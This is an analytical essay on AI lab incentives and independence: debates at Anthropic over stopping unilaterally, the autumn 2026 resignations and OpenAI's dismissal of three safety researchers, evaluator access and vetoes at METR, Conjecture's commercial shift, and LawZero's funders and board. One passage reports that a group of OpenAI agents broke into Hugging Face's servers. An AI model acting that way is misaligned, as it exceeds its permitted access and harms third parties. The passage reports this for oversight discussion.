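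Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, thinks it could backfire if the company stopped alone. He says several rivals don't believe in the risks and would think "This is awesome!" if Anthropic slowed down, because they would be more likely to win and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. He also argues that by staying in the race, Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals might copy. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky would still stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what the model wanted, he would ask whether stopping would lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop.

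That question leaves a lot of room for bias. Labs pay staff partly in shares, so the people who would have to argue for stopping could lose a lot of money if they succeeded. Some Anthropic employees plan to give much of that money to charity. They would lose less personally but would still have to give up donations they expect to do good.

The bias need not be financial. Shaya Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he argues that a company that justifies racing by distrusting its competitors has a reason to keep distrusting them. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of his motivated reasoning only after leaving. He also credits Anthropic with delaying its next frontier pre-training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. This is good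 evidence that concern about safety can slow a lab down, though the changes came during a period of public alarm and it isn't clear how much the safety staff influenced them.

In *Against SURA* (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), Scott Alexander (2026), a writer who doesn't work at a lab, worries about what happens if the careful people leave and the race continues. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can pause together near the end of the race and use very advanced AI for alignment research until a careless rival is about to catch up. On public benchmarks, though, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. The careful companies might have no more time than that, and less if another closed lab kept racing.

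Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people don't have to choose between the two plans, and expects that reasonable calls to stop will help even if the world never agrees on a pause. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that a company that races because it thinks it is good behaves just like one that openly wants to dominate.

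Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a safety-minded engineer turns down a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, somebody equally good who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. Halberstadt adds that an employee can influence decisions from inside and, if that fails, resign, which attracts more attention than never applying. Applicants, Halberstadt recommends, should say publicly before they start what would make them quit.

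However, if the labs can replace good engineers so easily, that is also a reason for engineers to join LawZero, which can't easily replace them. A lab would lose very little skill when an engineer moved there, but it would lose someone who might object to a dangerous release. How much that matters depends on whether the lab's leadership listens to objections.

### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

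Jacob Coxon's departure attracted the most attention, though he was not on a safety team. He had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic when he announced his resignation on 9 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate or to keep quiet. Coxon considered Anthropic's safety work sincere, but thought pressure to race forces a company to cut corners.

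His post got more than 115 million views, according to Antonin. Public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, and the labs' chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, this resignation was different because key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Hubinger was one of them. The warning therefore probably carried more weight because people who had not left supported it. If everyone took Bengio's advice, the next person to resign would have nobody inside to back them up.

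David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say which information it meant.

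The researchers disagree. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for firing him. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

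Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. That question may matter more than who was right, because METR learns a lot from conversations with lab employees. If those employees think they could lose their jobs over how they talk to METR, they will tell it less, even if OpenAI leaves METR's formal access unchanged.

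### What evaluators need from the labs

Benton took a different route from the one Bengio recommends. He left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI development while only the companies can examine the most advanced systems. Companies that agreed to slow down would also need legal protection, because they would risk prosecution under antitrust law. Benton thinks independent checks could help change the situation, but METR can examine those systems only if the companies give it access.

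Evaluators' agreements with the labs are mostly private, so outsiders know the terms mainly from what the two sides disclose. METR's agreements with Anthropic have variously let the company edit, redact or veto what METR publishes.

A veto can distort the public record even if a lab rarely uses it. Suppose an evaluator completes six favourable reviews and four critical ones, and the lab blocks two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, of which 75% are favourable instead of 60%. An evaluator could announce every review before starting it, so that readers would notice if one never appeared. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are the best evidence that METR hasn't become a friendly reviewer, but they don't show what it would do if a lab threatened to end its access.

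Evaluators can also depend on labs for income. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. The six companies that signed the White House Accord, by contrast, will hire their own auditors, and an auditor that specialises in frontier AI can't easily afford to lose one of so few potential clients. New York's new office avoids much of this problem, because the state will employ the evaluators and a developer that dislikes their findings can't replace them.

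Campaigners face the same test of independence. Public First Action would be campaigning against a major donor, Anthropic, if it backed a law that would stop the company from training its next model.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic joined the race

The two best-known attempts to build safer AI outside the established companies are now two of the leading labs. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return. In 2018 it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The following year it set up a for-profit arm to pay for compute, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

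OpenAI's non-profit board kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating progress, and eventually came to believe that pushing towards AI that can improve itself was desirable. Each change was easier to defend than moving directly to the last position would have been.

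Two cases can't show that every builder will end up the same way, and both companies have done safety research that might not have been possible without frontier models. But OpenAI changed its structure when it needed far more money for compute. Bengio expects a full-scale Scientist AI to need billions, which would put LawZero under the same pressure. ARIA avoided most of this pressure by deciding not to build models.

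### What investors and customers did to Conjecture

Conjecture never joined the frontier race, although it raised most of its early money from commercial investors. There is no public evidence that these investors told it what to research. By early 2024, though, Leahy was describing cognitive emulation as "the AI businesses actually want to buy" and looking for more enterprise partners. He wasn't surprised that an elegant way to make AI reliable was also what customers wanted.

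The belief that serving customers also advances safety research is convenient for a company, because it means the company never has to choose between the two. It is true of some work. A business that processes expense claims wants each step to be reliable, and so do people who worry about uncontrollable AI. But the business has little reason to pay for an "empty" language model, which might teach researchers a great deal but be no use for processing claims for years.

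Conjecture set out to replace the labs' models, but its later product, Tactics, relies on other companies' models and improves when they do. Commercial pressure or a shortage of money for training models would explain this shift equally well. Either way, if Tactics had become a large business, Conjecture would have had a financial reason to want the labs' models to keep getting better.

### LawZero's funders and board

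LawZero has no investors to satisfy. At its launch, LawZero (2025) promised to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, and PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* contrasted it with OpenAI's shift towards profit. But OpenAI also started as a non-profit, so non-profit status alone can't guarantee much.

LawZero has said it chose this structure to insulate itself from both government and market pressure, according to BetaKit's Alex Riehl. That will be difficult now that governments supply most of its money. If the Canadian and German commitment is paid in full, it will make up about 86% of LawZero's publicly known funding.

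Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". So far this seems to mean keeping LawZero's main compute in Canada, which shouldn't affect the research much. A more serious request would be to give a country's security services early access to the Predictor, or to withhold a result that could help a rival country. Neither government is known to have asked for either. But once LawZero has used this money to hire a hundred people, it will find such a request harder to refuse. Bengio may also hesitate, in his policy work, to criticise a government that pays for his laboratory.

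NVIDIA's donation of compute creates a different conflict. The company sells chips to the labs, so the slowdown Bengio wants could reduce its sales. The donation doesn't prove that NVIDIA influences LawZero. LawZero can protect itself by making sure it could continue without NVIDIA's help.

Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. He wants LawZero's board to help decide whom it works with, how it shares its research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". LawZero's *Team* page lists a board with a chair and three other directors, and a separate Global Advisory Council. LawZero doesn't appear to have published any limits on what its funders may ask for. It could publish its funding agreements, guarantee its researchers the right to report failures, and require the board to explain any exclusive licence. Even with these measures,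 if the staff and the main funders sided against the board, it would have no more power than OpenAI's board did.

LawZero also has close ties to the people who might judge its work. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025), and Bengio has helped grade AI companies for the institute's index. LawZero now hopes to work with some of those companies. Its team page also lists the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and the heads of two evaluators, METR and Transluce. METR would be an obvious choice to compare LawZero's guardrail with a lab's own, but it depends on the lab for access, and its chief executive is connected to LawZero.
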